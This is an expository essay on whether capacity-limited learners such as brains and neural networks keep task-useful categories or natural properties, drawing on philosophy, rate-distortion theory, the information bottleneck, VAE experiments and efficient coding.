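# Do capacity-limited learners represent useful categories or natural properties?

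## What the question asks

Brains and artificial neural networks take in far more detail than they can keep. An eye sends its picture to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibers, and a language model has to store whatever it learns from its training text in a fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A learner with such a limit keeps some differences between its inputs and drops others. Philosophers, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers disagree about which differences survive. One answer is that the learner keeps the distinctions that are useful for its tasks, and another is that it keeps the distinctions that exist in the world regardless of those tasks.

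An imaginary frog illustrates the disagreement. It lays its eggs in coastal pools that range from rainwater to brine, and the eggs survive only at moderate salinity. The frog has only two signals for salt, so it can distinguish only two kinds of pool. It could use one signal for pools below a certain salinity and the other for pools above it. Or it could use one for good pools, which are moderately salty, and the other for bad pools at both extremes. A short calculation confirms that sorting pools into good and bad is better for choosing a nest, but a frog that relies on it cannot tell rainwater from brine, which may matter at other times. In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva discusses Anderson's 2015 objection that an animal whose percepts follow payoff alone can tell that its situation is off, but not in which direction. A frog in a bad pool would not know whether to head inland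 or toward the sea.

### Features, limits and categories

A *feature* is a property of the input that a pattern of activity inside a network or brain represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early examples of features that nobody had instructed the networks to represent. In image-recognition networks, the first layers responded to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. In networks that read text, researchers examined neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length.

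Other papers define "feature" differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace (a set of directions in the space of a network's possible states), and leaves experiments to determine its meaning, if any. As a first approximation, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) requires that something inside the model correspond to an outside condition and that the model use that condition to carry out a task. Requiring use is reasonable for many purposes, but here it would prejudge the question by making every feature useful by definition.

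A *capacity limit* is any bound on what a learner can store or transmit. The limit may come from bits, units, weights, noise, energy or training time, and these can have different effects. A frog with only two signals has a hard limit, since it can sort salinities into at most two groups. If it instead has one noisy nerve, the limit is soft, and the frog confuses close salinities but not distant ones.

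A *task-useful category* groups inputs that call for the same response in a given task, however different they are otherwise. The frog's bad pools form one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a human example from Barsalou, the things to take from one's home during a fire. A cat, a passport and a hard drive belong together only in that situation, and one can infer almost nothing else about an object from knowing that it is on the list.

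A *natural property* marks a real similarity between things, regardless of what a learner wants from them. Categories based on such properties support inferences that the fire list cannot. A child who knows that the animal next door is a dog can guess what it eats, what noise it makes and roughly how long it will live, because the properties of dogs occur together.

Useful categories and natural ones overlap more than the frog's dilemma suggests. O'Connor, in *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, uses a geometrical test of whether a category respects similarity. A category passes if it is convex, meaning that everything between any two of its members also belongs to it. The frog's good pools and salty pools both pass. The good pools do so because any pool between two middling ones is also middling. Only the bad pools fail, because the good pools lie between their two halves.

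### Three senses of "natural"

Philosophers use "natural" to mean the opposite of "arbitrary" or, in David Lewis's word, "gerrymandered". This sense has nothing to do with being untouched by people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* entry, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and consisting entirely of carbon dioxide is more natural than being a cappuccino. Those who draw the distinction hold that it is objective, so that charge would have been the more natural property even if no intelligent life had ever existed.

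Counting shared properties cannot explain why a leopard is more like a lion than like a bridge. If gerrymandered properties count, any two objects share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Lewis proposed that sharing natural properties makes objects similar, and that other properties don't matter to similarity.

The best-known unnatural property is Nelson Goodman's "grue". For some future time *t*, a thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry describes a gemologist whose notebook records only green emeralds. Every emerald in the notebook is also grue, so the records seem to support "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well. Yet the two generalizations predict different colors for an emerald first examined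 after *t*.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. If "bleen" is the reverse of grue (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green), then people who learned "grue" and "bleen" as their basic color words would need a date to define "green" (grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen). Nothing in the grammar or logic of either language determines which is right. Goodman concluded that people project "green" because they have done so successfully many times before, which makes the preference a fact about speakers, whereas Lewis grounded it in the world. Some philosophers doubt that anything is natural apart from a learner's interests, and Franklin-Hall's *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (2014) proposes that natural kinds are the categories that would serve a wide range of agents with different aims and abilities.

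Scientists more often take a natural property to be a physical magnitude that an instrument can measure, such as salinity, mass or surface reflectance (the proportion of light a surface sends back at each wavelength). Magnitudes come in degrees, so a learner with few signals has to divide them into ranges. The chemistry of the pools doesn't set a boundary between fresh and salty. Such ranges also fit poorly with the idea that similarity depends on shared natural properties. Suppose every interval of mass, such as 100 to 105 kilograms, counted as somewhat natural, and the dissimilarity of two things were the sum of all the natural properties that only one of them has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a pebble would then be infinitely unlike a slightly heavier pebble, because infinitely many intervals contain one mass but not the other.

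A property can be natural in the philosophers' sense but less so in the physical sense. In Goodman's riddle, green is the natural property and grue the unnatural one. Yet O'Connor observes that no physical measurement matches color experience perfectly. Reflectance comes closest, and surfaces with nearly the same reflectance look alike, but surfaces with quite different reflectances sometimes look alike too. A network that learned "green" from human labels would have learned a property more natural than grue and less natural than reflectance.

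In machine learning, the usual stand-in for a natural property is a *latent factor*, a variable that generates the data. A researcher who creates thousands of pictures of squares with a program that takes size and position as inputs knows the latent factors, and can measure whether a network has recovered them from the pictures. According to Joshi and colleagues, such work generally assumes that hidden variables that people can interpret produce the observations through an unknown process, which the method tries to reverse.

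Scoring a network against the latent factors in the program that generated its data is convenient, but a latent factor is only as natural as the program that contains it. Someone could write a program with a single switch that makes squares green in the first half of the dataset and blue in the second, and a network that recovered the switch would get a perfect score for finding a property like grue. Ordinary photographs and text can't be scored this way, because nobody has a list of their true factors.

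### Frequency, the third candidate

A learner may also keep a feature because of how often something occurs in the input, whether or not the feature is useful. Frequency is easy to mistake for usefulness or for a natural property when all three favor the same categories. Martínez describes such a case in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*. The objects have two measurable traits, say length and weight, and fall into four equally common clumps. A learner that has only four signals, and must keep its reconstructions close to the true values on average, does best with one signal per clump. The resulting categories follow frequency, because the clumps are where objects are common. They also match a latent factor, because each clump comes from one of the four sources that generate the data. If each clump also calls for its own treatment, the categories are useful too.

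Useful categories can match natural ones, even for rare events. In O'Connor's example, a vervet monkey that sees a leopard 20 feet away should do exactly what it would do at 21 feet, because the two situations are physically almost the same. Useful and natural categories differ when one escape route works against both leopards and human hunters. The monkey then loses nothing by putting both in one category, although they have little in common besides the response they require. In *Games and Kinds*, O'Connor (2016) extends the point to language, arguing that words help people act successfully, so there is no reason to expect them to follow clusters of properties where success depends on something else.

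How common something is can differ from how useful it is to represent, because rare things can carry high stakes. Dalla Riva gives the example of a bird of prey, whose best code separates movements finely and the textures of still objects coarsely, even though still objects fill most of its view. Frequency also cannot show which properties of the emeralds are natural. Up to time *t*, the green emeralds and the grue ones are the same stones, so counting past cases cannot favor one description over the other.

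An experimenter can find out which candidate a feature follows by changing one and holding the others fixed. Suppose storms make brine common along the frog's coast, but the eggs' salt tolerance stays the same. A feature that follows frequency should then shift its cutoff to a higher salinity. If instead the pools stay the same and the eggs evolve to tolerate more salt, a feature that follows use should shift its cutoff. A feature that follows salinity itself still separates the saltier pools from the fresher ones in both cases.

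### Information, in bits and in fine differences

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a variable is, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Martínez notes in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* that bananas run from green through yellow to black and are best in the middle. Suppose there are eight equally common shades. Identifying a banana's shade takes three yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining options, so the entropy is 3 bits. Now suppose a learner can send one of two signals. If one signal covers the four greener shades and the other covers the four blacker ones, the receiver still has four options and needs two more questions, so the signal carries 1 bit. The same is true if one signal covers the four middle shades and the other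 covers the two at each end. Both ways of sorting the shades therefore carry the same amount of information, and this can also be true of ways of sorting the frog's pools. A limit on information restricts how much a learner can keep, but which differences it should keep depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

Frequency alone can break ties of this kind. If four shades make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of all bananas, the entropy of shade is 1.75 bits. A two-way signal that separates the most common shade from the other three carries one bit, because its two values are equally likely. A signal that separates the two rare shades from the two common ones carries only about 0.81 bits. A learner built to carry as much information as possible would choose the first signal, regardless of which shades were good to eat.

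*Fisher information* is more local, measuring how finely a code separates neighboring values of a stimulus. A nerve in the frog might fire 4 more spikes for each extra gram of salt per liter, while the count varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 2 spikes. If that variation follows a bell curve, the Fisher information is the slope divided by the standard deviation, squared, which is (4/2)² = 4. The smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have is the inverse of this, 1/4, so its typical error is at least half a gram per liter. Where the firing rate levels off, the slope falls to zero and the spike count no longer separates neighboring salinities.

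A code can distinguish values finely in one part of a scale and barely at all in another, and where it is most sensitive is a clue to what shaped it. If a frog's nerve is most sensitive around the most common salinities, frequency seems to have shaped the code. Usefulness is the better explanation if sensitivity instead peaks at the two salinities where eggs begin to die.

### What a name for a feature promises

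People who find a feature inside a network usually give it a human name, which implies a prediction about how the feature will respond to untested inputs. Suppose a biologist records from the frog that sorts pools into good and bad, but samples only pools from fresh to moderately salty. In that range, the signal for "good" comes on whenever the water is saltier, so the biologist labels it a "salt detector", and every test fits the label. But the signal turns off in brine, because it tracks whether a pool is good for the frog rather than how salty the water is. The sample contained no pool that could have shown the difference.

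The answer matters in practice because it affects when a feature's name will remain accurate. If features follow natural properties, a name such as "salinity" should still fit in new places and tasks. If they follow use, their names fit only while the payoffs stay the same, and if they follow frequency, only while the mix of inputs does. The same problem arises with real frogs. Martínez recalls that the physiologists who studied the frog's visual system in 1959 described it as detecting "accessible bugs", whereas on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory it detects "frog food". The two descriptions agree in a pond where all the insects are edible, but not when there is a poisonous beetle, which is an accessible bug but not frog food.

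Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, face this problem on a large scale. In a common method, a language model writes a short description of each feature, and researchers test whether the description predicts when the feature activates on new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that a high score does not establish what the feature does in the network, and that even random structure can score highly. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), named for the kind of failure to expect, treats the relation between extracted features and human concepts as an open question.

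Sometimes we can't determine what to call the thing a method has found, however carefully we analyze the same data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the available text, a method can recover the thing that changes, but we still have no grounds for calling it sentiment or topic. To tell them apart, someone would have to find or write text that breaks the pattern, such as cheerful text about a gloomy subject.

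## How a limit on information selects which differences are kept

Both ways of sorting the bananas carried one bit, so the size of the limit doesn't determine which to use. In rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect copies, the choice depends on the penalty assigned to each error. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) traces the theory to a 1959 paper by Claude Shannon. He had already studied how to send messages reliably over noisy channels, and in that paper he asked how few bits are enough when some loss is acceptable.

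### The best code for a given limit

Suppose a state of the world, x, occurs with probability p(x), and a learner stores a codeword, t, in its place. A noisy learner may store different codewords for the same state at different times, so its code is a table of probabilities, p(t|x). A *distortion function*, d(x,t), measures how bad it is for t to stand in for x. The *distortion*, D, is the average value of d(x,t). The *rate*, R, is the mutual information between state and codeword, I(X;T).

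Reducing distortion generally takes a higher rate. The best codes minimize the sum

D + R/β

where β sets the price of information. When β is small, each bit adds a lot to the total, and a coarse code is best. When β is large, bits are cheap and a fine code is worth having. Each value of β gives one point on a curve showing the lowest rate that can achieve each level of distortion. According to *Decision, Inference, and Information*, this curve is convex and never rises as the permitted distortion grows. In practice this means that the first bits remove the most error and later bits bring smaller gains.

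Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, set out the standard derivation of the best code. At the minimum, no small change to any p(t|x) can lower the total. Raising p(t|x) slightly changes the rate in proportion to log[p(t|x)/p(t)], where p(t) is how often the learner uses codeword t overall. It changes the distortion in proportion to d(x,t). The probabilities for each state must still sum to one, so raising one means lowering another. No such swap can help only if the two effects add up to the same amount for every codeword:

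log[p(t|x)/p(t)] + β d(x,t) = a constant for each x

Solving for the code gives

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−β d(x,t)) / Z(x)

The exponential makes a codeword less likely the more distortion it would cause for that state, and β controls how sharply. The factor p(t) makes commonly used codewords more likely for every state. If the exponential had no effect, every state would produce the same mix of codewords, and the rate would be zero. Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The frequency of each state matters through p(t), which is the average of p(t|x) over all states, weighted by how often each state occurs. Each equation therefore depends on the other, and the usual method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, alternates between them until the probabilities stop changing.

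Tightening the limit lowers β, which appears in the formula only as a multiplier of the distortion d. If two states have the same distortion for every codeword, the best code therefore treats them identically, however much capacity the learner has. The limit affects only how much the learner drops, and which differences it drops depends on the distortion function, weighted by frequency.

### Eight pools and one bit

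Suppose the frog's coast has eight equally common pools, with salinities from 1 to 8. The frog lays four eggs in a pool, and the payoff is the average number that survive: 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0, in order of salinity. The frog's code has one bit, so it has two signals. The frog's best estimate of a pool's payoff is the average payoff of all the pools that share its signal. Distortion is the squared error of that estimate.

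One code splits good pools (3 to 6) from bad ones (1, 2, 7 and 8). The good pools have payoffs of 3 or 4 eggs, averaging 3.5, and the bad pools have payoffs of 0 or 1, averaging 0.5. Every payoff is half an egg from its group's average, so the mean squared payoff error is 0.5², or 0.25. The salinity error is much larger because both groups have the same average salinity, 4.5. The squared errors average 1.25 among the good pools and 9.25 among the bad ones, or 5.25 overall.

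The other code splits low salinities (1 to 4) from high ones (5 to 8). The group averages are 2.5 and 6.5, and the salinity error is only 1.25. But each group contains payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the frog's best payoff estimate is 2 for every pool, with a mean squared error of 2.5. The table also includes codes with zero, two and three bits.

| Code | Bits | Payoff error | Salinity error |
|---|---|---|---|
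| No signal | 0 | 2.5 | 5.25 |
| Good or bad | 1 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Low or high | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Four payoff levels (1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, 4 and 5) | 2 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Four salinity ranges (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Every pool separate | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each one-bit code is as bad as no signal when scored by the other code's distortion measure. Both cases have the same capacity, pools and pool frequencies, so only the choice of distortion measure determines whether the code represents a useful category or a natural one.

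Extra capacity reduces the conflict between coding salinity and coding payoff, but only for a frog that codes salinity. With two bits, that frog estimates payoff as well as a frog that uses one bit for payoff alone. A frog that uses its second bit for payoff still can't tell rainwater from brine. A third bit wouldn't help it if payoff is the only measure of error, though it might help with a second task.

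The frog may not even need to estimate the payoff. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) measures distortion as regret, the payoff an agent loses by choosing the wrong action. To avoid regret entirely, a code only has to preserve which states have the same best action. If laying reduces the frog's payoff by the equivalent of two surviving eggs, the frog should lay in all the good pools and none of the bad ones. One bit is then enough for it to choose correctly every time, even though some error remains in its estimate of how many eggs will survive.

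These codes are hard partitions, in which each pool always gets the same signal. At a finite β the best code is soft. Suppose the two signals stand for 3.5 and 0.5 surviving eggs, and β is 0.5 (with the rate in nats, units of about 1.44 bits). For a pool where three eggs survive, the squared error is 0.25 under "good" and 6.25 under "bad". The formula makes "good" e³ (about 20) times as likely as "bad", so the frog gives that signal 95% of the time. For a pool where all four survive, it does so 99.8% of the time. Halving β lowers these figures to 82% and 95%, and the rate falls from about 0.85 bits to 0.52. The frog makes more mistakes of every kind, but most involve the pools closest to the boundary, where mistakes add the least squared error. As β increases with a fixed number of codewords, the solution approaches the hard grouping with the lowest distortion, as *Adaptive state-action abstractions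 via rate-distortion* (2026) notes for a related problem.

### Replacing the distortion function with a variable to predict

Someone has to supply the distortion function, and Tishby and colleagues regarded this as the main problem with the theory. Nobody knows exactly which parts of a sound wave the human brain uses to recognize speech, so nobody can write down the correct cost of distorting each part. They called an arbitrary choice of distortion function "an arbitrary feature selection". Their alternative, the *information bottleneck*, asks for a second variable, Y, that the code should help to predict. The best code then minimizes

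I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the rate, as before. The second gives credit for whatever the codeword reveals about Y. Minimizing the whole gives a code of the same form as before:

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−β KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the forecast of Y from the state itself with the forecast from the codeword, and it is zero when they agree. It takes the place of d(x,t) without having been assumed. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) accordingly describes the bottleneck as a special case of rate-distortion theory. However, the forecast from a codeword depends on which states share it, so the distortion changes as the code does. An algorithm that alternates between the equations can settle on different solutions from different starting points.

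T therefore loses whatever is irrelevant to Y. If two states give the same forecast of Y, they have the same divergence from each codeword and the same probability of producing it, so T can't be used to tell which of the two occurred. For example, a code for speech can drop the difference between two people saying the same word if Y is a transcript, but has to keep it if Y is the speaker's identity, in which case it can drop much of what distinguishes the words.

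In the pool example, let Y be whether a particular egg survives. The chance of survival is 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, depending on the pool. Knowing the exact pool gives about 0.59 bits of information about survival, and a two-bit code for the four chances keeps all of it. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) identifies this kind of code as a minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed summary that preserves everything X reveals about Y. The one-bit split into good and bad keeps about 0.46 bits, and the split into low and high keeps none.

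A careless choice of Y can still produce a useless code. Suppose Y is the average number of survivors, which takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 4 equally often. A signal that separates pools with 0 or 4 survivors from pools with 1 or 3 carries one bit about Y, and so does the signal that separates good pools from bad ones. The bottleneck scores the two signals equally because it measures only how much a signal reveals about Y, not how much the differences matter. Yet both groups under the first signal average two survivors, so it does not help in choosing where to lay. The method removes the need to specify how bad each mistake would be, but whoever chooses Y still decides which differences count.

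### How many bits a growing world requires

The amount of information a learner needs also depends on which errors it can tolerate. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2017) studied imaginary organisms in worlds with N equally likely states. They drew the penalty (distortion) for each possible confusion at random and set the penalty for a correct perception to zero. An organism's total loss is its average distortion plus r/β, where r is its rate and r/β represents the energy its neurons use. Marzen and DeDeo then computed the best codes for worlds of increasing size.

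The results depend on the *minimal confound*, the smallest penalty that any mistake can carry. If an organism tolerates an average penalty above this level, the number of bits it needs levels off as the world grows. When the number of states doubles, so does the number of states that the organism can confuse with any given one at little penalty. Its uncertainty before perceiving something and its remaining uncertainty afterward rise together, so the difference between them, which is the rate, stays about the same. Marzen and DeDeo compare this to searching a growing web, where a person can keep finding satisfactory pages with the same few keywords even as more pages match.

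With a simple code, log₂(1/P) bits are enough for a world of any size, where P is the fraction of all confusions whose loss is below the tolerated error. In one set of worlds, the losses followed an exponential distribution starting at zero, so small losses were common and large ones rare. An organism that tolerated 1% of the average loss from random guessing needed at most 6.6 bits, and one that tolerated 0.1% needed at most 10. The best codes used considerably fewer. Making the losses from some confusions far larger didn't change the pattern, as long as enough confusions with small losses remained.

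Below the minimal confound, no mistake is minor enough to ignore, so every added state makes the organism's task harder and the required bits grow in proportion to log N. Marzen and DeDeo conclude that if the world grows more complex faster than organisms become more efficient, evolution will leave organisms near the threshold, where they can barely make the finest distinctions.

In this model, the states an organism can safely confuse have nothing in common except the low penalty for confusing them. The organism therefore saves bits by forming useful categories rather than natural ones, but this result is built into the model, because random penalties leave no natural similarity for a category to follow. The number of bits needed also levels off because new states are assumed to be as easy to confuse with old ones as the old ones were with each other. Marzen and DeDeo contrast this with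 a continuous, bell-shaped range of values and squared error, where the number of bits needed is ½ log₂(σ²/D), σ² is the variance of the values, and D is the average squared error allowed. Widening that range always requires more bits for the same error. A coast with saltier pools than any before would be such a case, since the new pools would be too different from the old ones to share a signal without a large error.

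### Changing the loss in networks that compress images

Exact solutions are practical only for small problems like the eight pools. For images, researchers approximate them with a *variational autoencoder*, a network that reduces each image to a short list of noisy numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. The possible lists make up the network's *latent space*. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt image and the amount of information in the list (the rate). Most of these experiments use a β-VAE, in which β multiplies the rate instead of dividing it, so a larger β means a tighter limit.

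Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, changed how such networks measured error in the rebuilt image. The standard measure compares images pixel by pixel. The alternatives compare features that another network extracts from the two images, or use a critic network trained to tell real images from rebuilt ones. Small changes to pixels can change these measures only by a limited amount, but images that differ in many pixels can still score as close. They proved that, after suitable rescaling, the ideal code therefore never needs a higher rate under the alternatives than under the pixel measure. Networks trained on photographs of faces and everyday objects also stored less as the alternative measure was given more weight.

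They then held the rate at one of four targets by adjusting β during training, so that only the allocation of information could change. Networks trained with pixel error concentrated precision in a few of the latent numbers, while those trained with the alternatives spread it more evenly. The difference was small at the lowest target, where the networks stored little information to spread. This result supports the point that, in trained networks, the rate sets how much information is stored and the distortion measure sets how it is allocated. Strano and colleagues measured only how unevenly the networks spread precision, so the result does not identify which properties of a face gained or lost it.

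### Two causes of categorical memory

People asked to recall an object's size tend to err toward the average for its category. Bates and Jacobs (2019), in *Efficient Data Compression Leads to Categorical Bias in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, argue that a tight limit on capacity can produce this kind of *categorical bias* in two ways. First, when some values are more common than others, a learner with little capacity does best to recall everything as one of the common values, as with Martínez's clumps of objects. Second, the bias can come from the task. Even if all stimuli are equally common, mistaking a poisonous plant for an edible one is far worse than mistaking one edible plant for another, so a learner with little capacity does best to remember little besides whether a plant was edible.

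Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, tested both causes, frequency and task, with β-VAEs trained on 10,000 drawings of potted plants that varied in leaf width and leaf angle. Some networks only had to reproduce the drawings, most of which had very narrow or very wide leaves. Others were trained on all widths equally often and penalized mostly for confusing plants on opposite sides of a category boundary. Both kinds of network reproduced intermediate widths at high capacity, but at low capacity they reproduced nearly every plant as one of two typical plants, with a sudden change at the boundary. The reproductions alone therefore don't show whether frequency or the task produced a low-capacity network's two categories.

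In these experiments, limited capacity alone did not produce categories. When every plant was equally common and the network only had to reconstruct each one, a network with about 0.01 nats of capacity returned nearly the same blurred average plant for every input, while one with 31.6 nats produced almost exact copies. The task could also determine which property a network kept. Bates and Jacobs trained some networks only to detect changes in leaf width and others only to detect changes in leaf angle, with no penalty for poor reconstruction. Each network's code kept little information about the property that its task did not require. Low-capacity networks trained on photographs of apples, bananas and tomatoes, with a heavy penalty for misclassifying the fruit, reconstructed each image as the average of its kind.

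The evidence from people is consistent with both causes. In a 2019 experiment by Bates and colleagues that Bates and Jacobs review, participants learned to sort similar plants by one of two leaf properties. In a later memory test, their errors fell for the relevant property and rose for the irrelevant one. Other participants gave more correct answers when leaf widths clustered around a common value than when all widths were equally likely. In an older experiment by Kornbrot, listeners judged how loud tones were and lost more points for overestimates than for underestimates. They made fewer overestimates and more underestimates than listeners with equal penalties, as expected from a code sensitive to these penalties. The networks match human memory only qualitatively, because the simulations reproduce the kinds of errors people make but not the size of those errors.

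### How capacity, frequency and tasks distort a latent space

In *The geometry of efficient codes*, D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025) varied capacity, frequency and the task while keeping track of the latent factors. Each of their 200,000 images contains two vertical lines, or "corridors", one in the upper half and one in the lower. Each line can be in any of 13 horizontal positions, independently of the other. They trained β-VAEs with five latent numbers per image, three more than the two positions require, at five capacities from 0.3 to 10 nats. To compare two networks, they divided the distance between each pair of images in one latent space by the distance in the other.

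With balanced data and no task beyond rebuilding the images, the high-capacity network recovered the latent factors. It used two of its five numbers, one for each corridor's position, and the images formed a square in its latent space. At 0.3 nats the network still used one number per corridor, but each number encoded little more than left or right. The images clustered around four typical cases at the corners of the square, an effect the researchers call *prototypization*. These categories are coarse versions of the natural ones, and they group similar images. Besides the limit, this result depends on the data, in which every position was about equally common, and on the loss, which required the network to rebuild all of them.

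Next they made images in which the lower corridor was on the left ten times as often as on the right. At high capacity the latent space kept roughly its square shape, although the network now used four numbers. At low capacity one number tracked the lower corridor's position only when it was on the left. When the network was given an image with the lower corridor on the right, it reconstructed the image with that corridor in position 3, near the middle of the common range. D'Amato and colleagues call this *specialization*. Frequency alone accounts for the loss, because the positions on the right were as real as before and no task had made them less useful.

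Adding classification tasks produced *orthogonalization*, in which the network moved images from different classes apart and images from the same class together. In one task, a classifier trained jointly with the autoencoder determined whether the upper corridor was to the right of the lower one. The high-capacity network rotated its square by 45 degrees, so that one latent number was enough for the task and another helped to rebuild the rest of the image. At low capacity, the network kept only the number for the task, and the images formed two clusters. The network still encoded which corridor was further right, but it had lost most of the information about where each one was.

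In another task, the networks had to judge whether the corridors were aligned. The high-capacity network added a nearly binary signal for alignment and kept other numbers for the positions. The low-capacity network kept only the alignment signal. An image with both corridors on the far left and an image with both on the far right belong together for this task, although no corridor is in the same place in both images. The low-capacity code therefore represents a useful category that includes quite different images, much like the frog's category of bad pools.

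Tasks that required more distinctions needed more capacity. The left-or-right and alignment tasks reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.8 with 0.3 nats. A task with 25 classes, defined by dividing each corridor's positions into five ranges, needed 10 nats to do as well. At low capacity, the network kept only 9 of those classes apart and merged the rest. But at 10 nats, the network for this harder task rebuilt images more accurately than the networks for the easier tasks did at 0.3 nats, with a reconstruction loss of 0.06 against 0.15. The capacities differed as well as the tasks, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the task.

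The experiments show what each change does in a small, artificial world, where the two latent factors are also the simplest way to describe the images. Every network also had to reconstruct its input in addition to performing any task, which favored keeping the corridor positions when capacity allowed. D'Amato and colleagues leave open whether a bottleneck without reconstruction would produce the same distortions. They also trained a network on four tasks at once: the comparison, alignment and 25-class tasks, and a fourth based on which half of the image each corridor was in. The network performed well on all four with high capacity but learned only two with low capacity. In the low-capacity case, its representations of the images formed three clusters, one for each combination of answers to those two tasks that it still distinguished.

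## Perceptual codes fitted to frequency, to category boundaries and to reward

D'Amato and colleagues chose the capacity, data and tasks of their networks and then examined what the networks retained. Researchers who study eyes can measure how finely an animal separates neighboring stimuli and how often those stimuli occur around it, but they have to infer what shaped the animal's perceptual code. The main theory in this field, *efficient coding*, was originally based on frequency alone. Later versions added the categories an animal has to name and the rewards it stands to lose.

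### Barlow's proposal

In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons transmit information about the surroundings as efficiently as their limits allow. An *infomax code* carries as much information as its limit permits, regardless of how that information will be used. Fred Attneave had already pointed out that natural images are redundant. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* explains that the brightness of one pixel in a natural image predicts the brightness of nearby pixels well. The images an eye is likely to see are therefore a tiny fraction of all possible images, and an eye built to handle every possible image equally well would waste most of its capacity.

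Neurons can waste capacity by repeating what their neighbors send or by leaving part of their response range almost unused. Cells in the retina reduce the repetition. Light in the center of a cell's small patch of the image excites it and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, so the cell mainly signals how the light at the center differs from what would be expected given the surrounding light. An evenly lit wall produces little response. *Principles of perceptual representation*, a textbook chapter, reports that this removes much, but not all, of the correlation between retinal cells. In one study, a decoder that ignored the remaining correlations still recovered more than 90% of the information the cells carried about the stimulus.

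### Why a cell's response should follow rank

The other kind of waste occurs when a single cell uses some response levels more often than others. Suppose a cell's response can range from 0 to 1, but because of noise, the cells that receive its signal can distinguish only four evenly spaced levels. Two stimuli that produce the same level are then indistinguishable. If a fraction p of all stimuli falls in one level, two stimuli drawn at random both land there with probability p². The chance that they share any level is the sum of these squares, which is smallest when every level is equally common. With four equally used levels, the chance is 4 × (1/4)², or 25%. If one level took 70% of the stimuli and the others 10% each, it would be 52%. Equal use also carries the most information, 2 bits compared with about 1.36 in the uneven case.

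To use its levels equally, the cell has to respond according to rank. A stimulus that exceeds 30% of all stimuli should produce a response of 0.3, and the median stimulus a response of 0.5. The response should therefore follow the *cumulative distribution*, which gives the fraction of stimuli below each value. Its slope at a stimulus s is f(s), the frequency of that stimulus, so the response changes fastest where stimuli are most common. For a fixed amount of noise, Fisher information is proportional to the square of the slope, as in the frog's nerve. Infomax therefore requires this cell's Fisher information to be proportional to f(s)².

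Simon Laughlin tested the rule in 1981 on blowflies. He measured how often different contrasts occur in photographs of woodland and lakeside scenery. Contrast here is the difference between a point's brightness and the average brightness around it, divided by that average. He then flashed lights of various contrasts at flies and recorded from large monopolar cells, which receive signals from the fly's light receptors. The averaged responses of six cells lay close to the cumulative distribution of contrasts, without any fitted parameters.

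The same rule applies to groups of cells. Horizontal and vertical edges are more common than diagonal ones in natural scenes. *Principles of perceptual representation* shows that the preferred orientations of cells in a macaque's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, have a similar distribution. People are also better at telling apart orientations close to horizontal or vertical, which is called the *oblique effect*.

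In the four-level cell, the code that carries the most information also leads to the fewest mistakes, but this isn't true in general. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, give the example of two students taking a multiple-choice exam with four equally likely answers per question. One student can always rule out two answers but has to guess between the other two. The other picks the right answer 80% of the time and considers the other three equally likely. The first student has slightly more information per question, 1 bit compared with 0.96, but will score 50% while the second scores 80%. An infomax code is therefore best only when maximizing information also minimizes the learner's losses.

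### Edge detectors from a sparse code

The rank rule explains how precisely a cell should represent a given variable, such as contrast, but not which variables the cells should represent in the first place. Bruno Olshausen and David Field addressed that problem in 1996 with *sparse coding*. They assumed that each image is a sum of features, few of which are present at any one time. If sₙ is the brightness of pixel n, φ_dn is the contribution of feature d to that pixel, and v_d is how active the feature is, their method chooses the features and activities that minimize

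Σₙ (sₙ − Σ_d φ_dn v_d)² + λ Σ_d |v_d|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt image. The second penalizes activity, so the method tends to represent an image with a few strongly active features. Larger values of λ make the code sparser.

When Olshausen and Field applied this method to natural images, the learned features were short edges, each with its own position, orientation and width. They closely resemble the patterns that excite "simple cells" in the primary visual cortex. One edge feature can account for many pixels along a contour, so fewer features are needed to describe an image. The sparse autoencoders that researchers now use to study language models descend from this method.

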